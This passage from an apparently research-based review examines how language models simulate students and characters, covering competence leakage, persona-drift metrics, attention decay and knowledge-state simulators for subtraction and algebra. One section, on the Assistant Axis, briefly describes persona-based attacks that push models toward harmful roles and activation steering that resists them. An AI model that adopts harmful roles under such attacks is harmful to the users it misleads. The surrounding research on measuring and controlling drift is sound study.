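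Part of the disagreement arises because a leak requires the model both to be able to produce the forbidden content and to fail to hold it back. If *a* is the probability that it can produce the content and *h* is the probability that it then holds back, the leak rate is *a*(1 − *h*). For example, a weak model with *a* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.1 would leak 18 per cent of the time. A middling model with *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2 would leak 72 per cent of the time, although it is better at holding back. A strong model with *a* = 0.99 and *h* = 0.97 would leak about 3 per cent of the time.

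These numbers are invented, but the Gemma-4 family shows a similar rise and fall. For speech in an unknown language, net use was 12.8 points in the smallest model, 69.7 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 45.7 in the 31-billion-parameter model. Size alone doesn't ensure compliance, since net use was 71.2 points in the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The Norwegian reading test mostly reflects *a*. A model that ignores its persona scores at its own level, so a stronger model's score is further from the children's even if the model is no worse at role-play. All six models scored above 95 per cent, which leaves little room to see differences in how well they kept to the ten-year-old persona. When Balog and Bakken told the models to play a weak reader, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite complied and Llama-3.3-70B largely didn't, although their scores with the ordinary prompt were almost equal.

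Do and colleagues report that the Selective Flip Score falls as capability rises, but they measure capability by how often a model finds the right answer after generic feedback. The score subtracts half of that rate, so a negative relation is partly built into the arithmetic. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did change to the right answer least often, but it may have been unable to solve some of the problems.

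Xu and colleagues give the best evidence that capability can help. When they replayed the teachers' questions, more capable models generally broke the profile less often. The choice of questions puts GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage, but it doesn't obviously favour GPT-5.5 over GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini. But the models also differ in their training, and Xu and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause.

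The tasks also require different abilities. In Zhang's scenes, the prompt identifies the secret and the character only has to leave it out. Raphael's profile gives a rule that the model must apply to each new problem, even when the teacher's question suggests another method. To resemble a class of Norwegian children, a model must also know which questions such children miss and how often, and following instructions perfectly would not give it that knowledge.

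A model could therefore be excellent at one task and poor at another. Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never used a hidden fact, while the closely related Gemini-3.7-Flash was the least childlike reader. The abilities may still overlap. GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in two of the studies, changed to the right answer 92 per cent of the time after generic feedback on Malrule, and its net use of unheard speech was 80 points in one of Zhang's tests. Running the same models on all the tasks would show how closely the abilities are related.

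### When more reasoning helps

Many models can reason in writing before they reply. In Zhang's scenes, this removed most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's leaks of foreign speech, and its characters still used speech they had understood. Qwen3.8-27B improved even more on unheard speech, where leakage fell from 73 to 18 points, and its use of permitted information rose from 61 to 100 per cent.

Reasoning helped few other models. Across seven open-weight models, it raised net use by 0.8 points for unknown languages and lowered it by 8.5 points for unheard speech, with Qwen3.8-27B accounting for almost all of the decrease. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on unknown languages, where its net use rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply still gave the location of the wallet.

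The evidence from simulated pupils is equally mixed. In the algebra study by An and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning removed the few errors that the struggling student had made. In the study by Do and colleagues, Qwen3-80B-Thinking similarly changed to the right answer more often than the version without extended reasoning, but the differences on Malrule were only 1 or 2 percentage points.

Reasoning did help DeepSeek-V3.2 write wrong options for multiple-choice problems. With reasoning, it reproduced 52 per cent of the human-written ones, up from 34 per cent without. It also almost never included the correct answer by mistake, whereas without reasoning it did so about 0.39 times per problem.

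Reasoning may help a model with whatever it is trying to do. A model that uses the extra steps to check what the character heard will leak less of its own knowledge, but one that uses them to solve the equation will do better at maths than the pupil it is playing. In the wrong-options task, the model's goal was to produce errors. This would explain why the same setting can help in one study and hurt in another, but nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying only what the model reasons about.

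Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. High effort led to slightly fewer violations when the model was given only the teacher's question, but more when it was also given the earlier conversation. The model may have used the extra reasoning to work out what the teacher meant, and the best reply is often one that Raphael could not give. It may also have attended less to the profile, which was many turns above the latest question.

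## Persona drift and how it is measured

Persona drift is a change in how a model expresses a persona over a conversation, measured against an earlier point in the same conversation. For example, if a model attends less to Raphael's profile as a lesson goes on, his replies should change.

Drift is separate from competence leakage. If Raphael borrows correctly in every answer, he leaks competence but does not drift. A pupil whose answers start short and hesitant and end up long and cheerful has drifted, even if he still can't borrow. If Raphael follows his wrong rule for ten minutes and then starts to borrow, he has both drifted and leaked competence. Even then, you can't tell from a drift score whether anything has gone wrong, because a pupil designed to learn should change too.

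### Agreement with the description and with earlier lines

One way to look for drift is to have a model judge check every line the character speaks. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three small open-weight models that played students, patients and conversation partners in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. Their *prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the persona description. If *P* is the description, *r*ₜ is line *t* out of *T*, and *J*(*x*, *y*) is 1 when the judge finds *y* consistent with *x* and 0 otherwise, the score is

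(1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ).

*Line-to-line consistency* compares each line after the first with everything the character said before it:

(1/(*T* − 1)) Σ min *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ),

where the sum starts at the second line and the minimum runs over all earlier lines *i*. A line therefore scores 0 if it contradicts even one earlier line.

Suppose three versions of Raphael each solve four problems that need borrowing, explaining their method each time, and the judge counts a change of method as a contradiction.

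| What the pupil does in the four answers | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows every time | 0 | 1 |
| Uses his wrong rule twice, then borrows twice | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Borrows once, then uses his wrong rule three times | 0.75 | 0 |

The first pupil's answers are perfectly consistent with each other but never follow his brief. The third pupil is the most faithful of the three but has the worst line-to-line score, because each of his later answers contradicts his first. Neither average shows drift directly, so one has to look at the line scores in order to find it. For example, a pupil who borrowed twice and then went back to his wrong rule would have the same two averages as the second pupil, although he changed in the opposite direction.

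The first pupil's pattern also occurs in practice. When Gemma-2B played the student, its line-to-line consistency was 0.93 but its prompt-to-line consistency was only 0.51, so its lines mostly agreed with one another while about half conflicted with the student's description. These descriptions gave each student a preferred way of learning, such as lectures or interactive exercises, so the scores measure consistency with the student's preferences, not with what he knows. They may also overstate the models' consistency, because the software restated their role at each step and regenerated lines that fell outside it.

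To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate excerpts on a scale of 1 to 6, then grouped the ratings as "consistent" or "inconsistent". In the student dialogues, the judge and the people agreed about 90 per cent of the time on both scores. Percentage agreement can mislead when nearly all lines are consistent, since two raters who always answered "consistent" would agree completely. The researchers therefore also report Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

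The paper gives two versions of the average kappa. In its text, the judge's agreement with people is 0.400 and people's agreement with one another is 0.063, while its tables give 0.552 and 0.303. In both versions, the judge agrees with people more than they agree with one another, but people who disagree so much about what counts as consistent are a weak standard for any judge.

Both scores also treat change as an error. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds and that their measures may penalise a justified change. A simulated pupil who learns to borrow in subtraction after a good explanation would lose points on both.

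### Asking the same questions again

The third score from Abdulhai and colleagues is *Q&A consistency*. A model writes questions about the persona description, together with the answers that the description implies. After each turn, it answers the same questions from the dialogue so far, and the score is the share of these answers that match the original ones. For Raphael, a question might be what he does when the top digit is smaller than the bottom one.

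Answering questions about a character from the whole dialogue can reveal a change that no single line makes obvious. A patient whose description says she avoids crowds might speak warmly about one party, then another, until a reader of the whole conversation would conclude that she likes crowds. But this method misses changes in traits that the questions don't cover. A long stretch in character at the start may also outweigh a change near the end, because the answers are based on the entire dialogue.

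It was also the score on which the judge and people agreed least. Agreement ranged from 78 per cent in the patient dialogues to 49.6 per cent in open-ended conversation. The paper lists a kappa of 0.504 beside the lower figure. On yes-or-no ratings, a kappa that high requires agreement of at least 75 per cent, so the two numbers can't both come from the same ratings.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, also repeat questions but compare the answers with the character's own first answers. Their characters seek advice, for example about money or a relationship. Before the conversation, Luo and Laban ask each character what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They repeat the questions at set points during the conversation, in a separate call to the model so that the questions don't become part of the dialogue.

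An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift at turn *t* is

1 − cos(*E*₀, *E*ₜ),

where *E*₀ and *E*ₜ are the vectors for the first answer and the answer at turn *t*, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first answer has the vector (1, 0).

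| Turn | Vector | Cosine with the first answer | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 15 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Luo and Laban sum up a whole conversation by the area under the curve of drift against turns. If straight lines join the points, the area here is 5 × (0 + 0.04)/2 + 5 × (0.04 + 0.2)/2 + 5 × (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.2. A character that moved to 0.2 by turn 5 and stayed there would finish only half as far from its first answer, but its area would be larger, at 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, because it was away from that answer for longer. The last value is therefore a better measure of where a character ends up.

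The Raphael who always borrows would score close to 0 on this measure, since his first answers would already be out of character. The distance also doesn't show how the answers changed. "I can borrow" and "I can't borrow" share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors may be close together, while a harmless change of subject may move the vector a long way. Luo and Laban assume that rewording an answer leaves its embedding nearly unchanged, and defend the score with a theoretical argument.

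Luo and Laban's human annotators also checked for *echoing*, in which one speaker takes over the other's role, as when a client starts advising the adviser. When the software passed the conversation on in the usual way, the annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on which models were talking. Luo and Laban then relabelled the history so that each model's own lines were marked as its own and the other speaker's as its partner's. After this change, the annotators found no echoing, although a model judge still reported it in 3 to 24 per cent of conversations.

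The relabelling also lowered the drift scores, but by only 0.006 to 0.042. Some of what looks like a model forgetting its character may therefore be caused by the software, because a model can hardly continue its own lines if it cannot easily distinguish them from the other speaker's. Echoing changed greatly while the embedding score changed only modestly, which also suggests that the score is not very sensitive to a character giving up its role.

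### Characters who describe themselves correctly

Asking a character about itself may be the wrong way to find out how it behaves. Two studies by the same group tested this with personas that have symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Psychologists have a questionnaire for these symptoms with matching forms for the person and an observer, each scored from 0 to 36.

The first study, *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of symptoms. Each persona then talked about its working day for 18 turns with a listener that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the persona filled in the questionnaire about itself, and three model judges that had not seen the persona description filled in the observer's form based on the conversation.

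The second study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), used five models and mainly student personas, who talked to a friend about school for nine turns. Half of the conversations were unscripted. In the other half, the software asked prepared questions about lessons, group work and homework, each followed by "Can you help me understand that better?" and "What do you mean by that?" The table gives the change in both scores between the first and last measurement.

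| Conversation | Symptom level | Change in self-report | Change in observers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day, free | High | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| Working day, free | Moderate | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| School, free | High | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| School, free | Moderate | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| School, prepared questions | High | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| School, prepared questions | Moderate | +1.2 | −0.1 |

In free conversation, the personas kept describing themselves as before but showed fewer symptoms. In the first study, the average observer rating of the high-symptom personas fell from 17.5 at the start to 14.0 at the end. The drop ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

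The judges in the first study rated everything the persona had said so far, so part of the decline could have come from how they read longer texts. In the second study, the judges saw only the latest three turns and the decline remained, so text length is unlikely to explain it.

The decline is harder to interpret. A student asked about her homework has a reason to mention that she lost the worksheet. If the conversation has moved on to a friend's birthday, she may have no occasion to show that she is disorganised, and the observer's rating will fall although she has not changed. The prepared questions kept creating such occasions. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* presents the lack of occasion as an important alternative to the explanation that the model had lost the persona, and warns that prepared questions may just draw out the same symptoms repeatedly. Neither study rated real people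 in free conversation, and their ratings might fall in the same way.

Self-reports may also fail to reflect how a model behaves, even before a conversation could change anything. A model told only "You are a student" gave itself an average score of 18.2 on the questionnaire, about the same as the personas with moderate symptoms (18.0), but the judges rated it at 4.4 when it described a school day. Similarly, if a developer checks on Raphael at turn 20 by asking whether he can borrow, the model may answer "no" and then borrow on the next problem.

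Five psychologists checked the judges by rating 20 of the personas' descriptions of a working day. The average human and model ratings agreed very well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect), although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99. But these were single descriptions, whereas the finding about drift depends on ratings of conversations. In the first study, the correlation between the judges' ratings fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The human check provides little evidence about the late ratings, on which the result depends most.

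### A direction inside the model

Researchers can also measure drift from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text, without reading its replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in these activations for a direction that separates the model's default character, the helpful assistant, from all the other characters it can play.

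For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they wrote five system prompts and asked the model 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A model judge removed the replies that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for replies given as the ordinary assistant. The Assistant Axis is

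*v* = *a* − *r*,

where *a* is the assistant's average vector and *r* is the mean of the vectors for roles that the model played fully. To follow a conversation, they averaged the activations over each reply and projected the result onto *v*. A high value means that the model is close to its assistant character, and a falling value means that it is moving away.

They applied this to conversations of up to 15 turns in which three open-weight models, without system prompts, talked to users played by other models. The three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with programming or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of their own minds.

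The evidence that a reply's position on the axis is meaningful comes from interventions rather than human ratings. When Lu and colleagues shifted the model's activations away from the assistant by adding a vector, the model became more willing to claim a human name and birthplace. Shifting them towards the assistant made it harder to persuade the model to adopt a harmful role. The method needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a proprietary model.

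For simulated characters, distance from the assistant is desirable. A model playing Raphael should be far from the assistant end of the scale, and movement towards it might be an early sign that he is about to explain borrowing in subtraction like a tutor. But a fall in the value wouldn't show whether the model was becoming more like Raphael or more like another character, such as a pirate, because the axis measures only distance from the assistant. The value also wouldn't show whether he could borrow. A designer would need a separate direction for those questions, and nobody has shown that one exists for a specific gap in arithmetic.

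Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift by stopping the projection from falling below a set value. This cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. The technique would hinder role-play designers, because it keeps the model close to its assistant persona.

### How much models differ

The widest comparison between models, *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also concerns the assistant's character. It studied what happens to that character during long programming sessions, in which a model edits files and runs commands for hours. The researchers copied the state of a real session at 12 points and asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?", leaving the original untouched. A model judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual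 assistant. "I don't have preferences" would get a 3, and enthusiastically choosing Python would get a 0.

For comparison, the same questions were asked after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns as the real session. The drift gap is the average rating after the filler minus the average rating after the real session.

Across 23 models, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +1.00 for Kimi K2.6, though the Kimi figure comes from a single point in the session. Command R7B's negative gap means it sounded slightly more like an assistant after the real session. Among the models tested at all 12 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, at +0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap. In a September 2026 extension,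 the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

The session that the 23 models continued came from Claude, so models from other companies may have picked up Claude's way of talking. Ding and colleagues have not tested the models on sessions the models produced themselves.

An extension of the work covered 57 sessions with fewer models. The gap was already present at the first measurement in a session and shrank slightly afterwards, whereas "drift" suggests a slow decline. It also did not depend on the particular session, since text from an unrelated session produced a similar gap.

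The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. With the main judge, the average over the 57 sessions was +0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, but when five judges rated the answers, some of their averages were positive and others negative. The judges agreed better about which models drifted more, so the ranking of models is more trustworthy than any single figure. Ding and colleagues also counted features that don't require a judge, such as hedging phrases, expressions of liking and blank lines, and found a similar shift in the session they studied most closely.

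None of this measures whether a model keeps to an assigned character. A model that names a favourite language has departed from the assistant's usual manner, but a model playing a programmer in a novel should have a favourite. Models with a large gap might even be more ready to take on roles. The results do show that models given the same history can differ greatly, so a designer can't assume that a drift measurement from one model applies to another.

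### The attention-decay hypothesis

Much of this work builds on an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. At the time, the usual test models were LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. They gave two copies of the same model different system prompts and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be very happy.

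To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. They then used a short program to estimate the probability that the reply was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring program, so they didn't need people or a model to judge the replies. Such programs can check a reply's language or format, but they would miss most of what makes a character.

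Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen but could infer from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues proposed that drift comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next word. The weights add up to 1, so as the conversation grows, less may be left for the system prompt. The researchers measured the prompt's share, π, in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen during the replies too.

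They report that the two happen together but don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. To test this further, they raised the prompt's share from π to π*ᵏ*, with *k* between 0 and 1, and reduced the other weights to match. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.1 becomes about 0.32. The model then followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and worked better in the later turns. These results fit the hypothesis, but strengthening a prompt would probably help no matter why the model had neglected it.

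Later studies have found similar declines. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which compares ways of reminding a model of its role, cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. It also cites Patel and colleagues (2026), who argue that attention has no way to concentrate on the task when distracting text builds up.

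Other evidence suggests that length alone does not cause drift. The student personas with ADHD faded over nine turns of free talk but not over nine turns of prepared questions. This doesn't rule out attention as a cause, because a question about homework could direct the model back to the part of its prompt about how the student works. In the programming sessions, real work made the models sound less like assistants, but long filler text did not.

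The conversations that Lu and colleagues studied are harder to explain with this hypothesis, because the models moved away from their usual character even though they had no system prompt that could lose its share of attention. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. That message also depends on what came before, so the history may still matter indirectly. But a model that responds mainly to the latest message could change character as easily in the second turn as in the twentieth.

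A rival explanation is that models fall back on whatever character their training reinforced most. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses this idea to explain how models behave when they talk to each other without a person. The explanation fits the ADHD personas, whose ratings fell towards those of a model with no assigned symptoms. It fits less well with models that drift away from the assistant character in emotional conversations or after hours of programming, since developers train that character most deliberately. Drift towards the default and drift away from it may have different causes, but a measure that reports only the distance from the starting point would give both the same score.

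## Recording what a student knows and deciding the answer before it is worded

Most of the open-weight models that Zhang tested could say that a character had not heard a remark but still made the character repeat it. Some designers therefore give the model less to decide. A program outside the model stores the pupil's knowledge state, a record of what he knows, doesn't know and wrongly believes. When the teacher sets a problem, the program uses this record to work out which steps the pupil gets right and what answer he reaches, and the model only puts the result into words.

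For the pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, the program would work out 63 for 182 − 125 and pass that number and the steps behind it to the model. The model can still borrow, but the program has already done the subtraction. SimStudent and Betty's Brain also answered from a stored record of what they had learned, and a language model adds fluent conversation to that design.

Few systems both record what the student knows and decide the answer before the model words it. Many keep the record outside the model but let the model read it and choose the answer, so the model's own knowledge can still affect the reply.

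### Five levels of specification

Yuan and colleagues grade simulated students on five levels, according to how much the designer has specified about what the learner can draw on at a given moment, where its systematic errors come from, and what changes its knowledge.

*Agent4Edu* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates learners on a practice website and tracks each learner's proficiency with separate statistical tools. MATHVC, a virtual mathematics classroom, gives each simulated pupil a list of the quantities in a problem and deliberately includes mistakes in the list.

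| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing about knowledge, errors or change | A prompt for "a typical fifth-grader" |
| E1, static bounded | A fixed set of knowledge, gaps or errors | GPTeach, where a student might stay confused about one programming concept for the whole session |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | A level of knowledge that changes with practice or progress through a course | *Agent4Edu* |
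| E3, misconception-structured | Stable wrong rules or partial procedures that produce the errors | MATHVC |
| E4, calibrated or learned | Knowledge and its changes, both fitted to data from real learners | A subtraction pupil who learns at a rate estimated from lessons with real children |

The paper gives no examples for E0 and E4, so the first row uses a bare prompt and the last an imagined system.

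Yuan and colleagues also provide a checklist. For E1, the designer must name what the student can't do, such as two-digit subtraction with borrowing, and say where the system enforces this limit. E2 adds a rule for updating the state. E3 adds a list of misconceptions and evidence that each one produces similar errors on similar problems. For E4, the simulator must predict real students' future answers, and its learning curves must resemble theirs.

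A system qualifies for a level only if it also meets the requirements of all the lower ones. Raphael's profile states his wrong rule exactly, as E3 requires, but his designers don't want him to learn, so he has no updating rule and can't be rated above E1. The student profiles that Lu and Wang wrote in 2024 have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues call them a textbook case of E3, but don't describe any way for the profiles to change. How a simulator produces errors and whether it learns are separate properties, and it is hard to rate both on a single scale.

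### A knowledge state for the subtraction pupil

Suppose we want a version of Raphael who can learn. His record could look like this.

| Knowledge component | Status | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction facts up to 20 | Mastered | Subtracts correctly within a column |
| Naming ones, tens and hundreds | Mastered | Lets him name the columns |
| Borrowing from the next column | Misconception | Takes the smaller digit from the larger |
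| Checking a subtraction by adding | Not mastered | Leaves the answer unchecked |

For 274 − 138, the program gets 1 in the hundreds, 4 in the tens and 4 in the ones, so the student answers 144 instead of 136. The record determines which problems he gets wrong, so nobody has to tell the model how often to be wrong.

The updating rule must specify which of the teacher's remarks change the record. Ambati and colleagues wrote such rules for the simulated students in *AdaTutor*. Praise, a request to try again or the bare answer leaves the record unchanged. The record changes from misconception to mastery only if the teacher displaces the wrong belief and also supplies a valid method or helps the student derive one. If the teacher only shows that the belief is wrong, the student may be left with no method at all. The rules give these results when applied to a lesson on 182 − 125.

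| What the teacher does | Borrowing afterwards | Next answer to 274 − 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Says "try again" | Misconception | 144 |
| Says that the answer is 57 | Misconception | 144 |
| Explains carrying in addition | Misconception | 144 |
| Shows that he can't swap the digits, but not what to do instead | Not mastered | Gets stuck at 4 − 8 |
| Shows that he can't swap the digits, and how to borrow a ten | Mastered | 136 |

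This pupil never re-solves a problem just because somebody objects. But he might still do badly on the Selective Flip Score, which measures whether a pupil moves to the right answer after feedback on his own misconception and not after other feedback. The test's targeted comments may point to the error without explaining the correct method. Under these rules, such comments could keep him from ever reaching the right answer, and he would then score 0. The designer has to decide whether pointing to the error should be enough, which depends on how close the pupil already is to understanding and is a judgement about teaching as well as software.

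The rules also make learning sudden, since one good explanation changes the status from misconception to mastery. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing makes it gradual. If *p* is the probability that the pupil has mastered borrowing, and *t* is the chance that he learns it from one good explanation, then each good explanation raises *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*. With *p* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.3, three explanations raise it to 0.37, 0.56 and 0.69. The value of *t* has to come from data on real pupils for the speed of learning to be realistic.

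Another choice is how finely to divide the knowledge. To work out 503 − 267, a pupil must borrow from a column that contains 0. Many children who can borrow from an 8 can't yet do this. If the record had a single component for borrowing, the simulated pupil would master both skills at once.

### How a program answers an algebra question

An and colleagues, whose prompts barely lowered a model's scores on SAT algebra questions, also built a simulator in which the model does not decide the answer. They call its record of what the student knows a Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph, where "stochastic" means that chance helps decide each answer.

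A language model broke an algebra textbook into 864 small units of knowledge, and people checked the results. Each unit links two things, such as "translating a sentence" and its first step, "locate the 'equals' word". Of these, 461 are definitions, 302 are mostly steps in a procedure, and 101 concern which method to use. A simulated student is a list of 864 probabilities, one for each unit. The probabilities are between 0.85 and 0.99 for the near-expert, between 0.5 and 0.7 for the average student, and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the struggling student.

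One of the questions is about gasoline. Alan drives 100 miles a week, his car travels 25 miles per gallon, and a gallon costs 4 dollars. He wants to spend 5 dollars less each week. Which equation gives *m*, the number of miles he should cut? Each mile costs 4/25 of a dollar, so the right answer is (4/25)*m* = 5, which is option D. The wrong options are:

- A: (25/4)*m* = 95
- B: (25/4)*m* = 5
- C: (4/25)*m* = 95

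An and colleagues list the six textbook units the solution needs, which they call its chain. They also make a *distractor map*, which links a failed step to the wrong option it would produce.

| Unit | Type | Wrong option if only this step fails |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is a letter that stands for a changeable number | Definition | None |
| Converting units relies on multiplying by 1 | Choice of method | B |
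| To convert, multiply by a unit fraction | Procedure | B |
| Find the word that means "equals" | Procedure | C |
| Translate the left side | Procedure | C |
| Translate the right side | Procedure | C |

Option A isn't in the map because reaching it takes two errors. The solution also has a seventh step, combining dollars per gallon with miles per gallon to get dollars per mile. The textbook never states this as a general principle, so the researchers give such steps a separate success rate.

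To answer the question, the program goes through the steps. For each unit, it makes a random draw to decide whether the student knows it, using her mastery probability *p* for that unit. If she knows it, a second draw gives her a 5 per cent chance of a careless slip, so she gets the step right with probability 0.95*p*.

The simplest rule requires every step to succeed. It comes from DINA, a model used in educational measurement, in which strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another. If the average student has a 0.6 chance of knowing each unit, her chance of knowing all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. Slips and the seventh step reduce her chance of getting every step right to about 2 per cent, so a student who knows more than half the algebra would fail almost every long question.

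An and colleagues therefore give the units unequal weights. They first raise the mastery of each definition from *p* to 1 − 0.3(1 − *p*), so that 0.6 becomes 0.88. They then leave definitions out of the decision, so forgetting one can make the student hesitate in her explanation but can't make her answer wrong.

For the gasoline question, this helps very little. Five units and the seventh step still count, so the average student gets everything right only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The estimate is low partly because the program draws each unit separately, even though someone who can translate the left side of a sentence into algebra can usually translate the right side too. If one draw covered the three translation units and another covered the two conversion units, the chance would be about 19 per cent.

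Guessing matters too, because the question has four options. In the first version of the program, a student who failed a step still had a 25 per cent chance of answering correctly. As described, the final rule always gives that student a wrong option, but the published scores suggest that guessing stayed in. The struggling student must have scored roughly 25 to 27 per cent before the researchers stopped counting definitions. With mastery probabilities of 0.3 or less, she could hardly have scored that high on chains of several steps without guessing.

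After the program chooses an option, a language model receives the student's relevant knowledge, the steps that succeeded or failed, and the chosen answer. The model then writes a first-person explanation that leads to this answer. In all 1,895 simulated responses, the answer in the explanation matched the one the program had chosen.

### From 44 to 85 per cent

The near-expert answered 85.2 per cent of the questions correctly, the average student 57.8 per cent and the struggling student 44.1 per cent. The student without the early material scored 48.5 per cent, and the one without the advanced topics 59.9 per cent. With the seven prompting methods, the scores had stayed between 86.5 and 100 per cent.

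An and colleagues also added the mechanisms one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version | What it adds | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One random draw for each unit, and guessing after a failure | Already separates the students |
| 2 | Careless slips | −9.5 points for the near-expert, at most −2.1 for the others |
| 3 | Definitions no longer decide the answer | +14.0 to +19.5 points |
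| 4 | The distractor map | None |

The map can't affect accuracy because it is used only to select between wrong options. It was meant to make the errors more realistic, but it determined the option in just 19 of the 1,895 responses. About 775 responses were wrong, so the map accounts for 2 or 3 per cent of the errors. The program picked the other wrong options at random, so a teacher usually couldn't diagnose the student from the option she chose.

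The errors fell on more suitable questions than those of the prompted models. The error rate of the student without the early material was 21.7 points higher on the skill she had never learned than on the others. As a control, An and colleagues scattered the same number of errors at random, which gave a difference of 6.2 points. For the student without the advanced topics, the difference was 7.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the control. This is weak evidence, since random placement alone produced a difference of 6.2 points for the first student.

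This student also did worst on questions that mixed early and advanced material, getting 48.3 per cent correct, compared with 62.5 per cent on questions that needed only advanced material. An and colleagues explain that mixed questions have longer chains of steps, and each step is another chance to fail. The rule therefore makes long questions hard even when the student knows much of the material needed.

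This evaluation doesn't use real pupils' answers either. The researchers chose the mastery probabilities by hand, and the scores follow from them. If they had given the struggling student probabilities of 0.3 to 0.5, she would have scored higher. The spread from 44 to 85 per cent shows that a designer can set a simulated student's level and that the model will perform at that level, which was not achieved with prompts. It doesn't show that a real student with such gaps would score 44 per cent. An and colleagues name this as a limitation. A direct test would be to estimate a real student's mastery from half of her answers and use that estimate to predict the other half.

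### When the model reads the record

In Lu and Wang's earlier, much simpler design, the model only reads a list of the student's knowledge components. The list can include a pair that she confuses, such as two principles of interface design. The model should then choose the wrong one when both are among the options.

Yuan and colleagues report that the simulated students found roughly the same questions difficult as real students did. This older work compared its simulation with people, which the knowledge graph work did not, but it covered only 20 questions and 100 real students. A prompt alone still can't prevent the model from ignoring the list.

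*Embracing Imperfection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with 5,000 records of work collected from 100 real students learning Python, 50 from each. A language model reads 40 of a student's records and builds a graph of programming concepts that includes an assessment of how well the student has mastered each one. For a new task, the model first predicts in words what the student will do, including any likely mistake. It then writes a program to match the prediction. In each of up to three rounds, it produces two candidates and keeps the one that fits better.

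The remaining ten records provide real programs to compare with the simulated ones. Wu and colleagues report a 100 per cent improvement in accuracy and realism over earlier methods. They assume that a student's knowledge stays the same during the week the records were made, so the design reproduces a student at one moment but can't simulate a lesson.

Gao and colleagues also set up each simulated learner from real answer records, but they let its state change. One statistical model estimates the learner's general ability, and another tracks proficiency in each topic. The software also stores past exercises, and related practice strengthens the memory of them. The language model reads this information, works through the next exercise and produces an answer. So a weak learner's wrong answer depends on the language model acting on a description of weakness, as with an ordinary prompt.

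### Updating the state before replying

In a lesson, the record has to change as the teacher speaks. *Teach AI How to Code* (Jin et al., 2024) presents an early agent of this kind, which a person teaches in order to learn programming. The agent follows a reflect-then-respond order, first updating its record with what it has learned from the conversation and then replying from that record.

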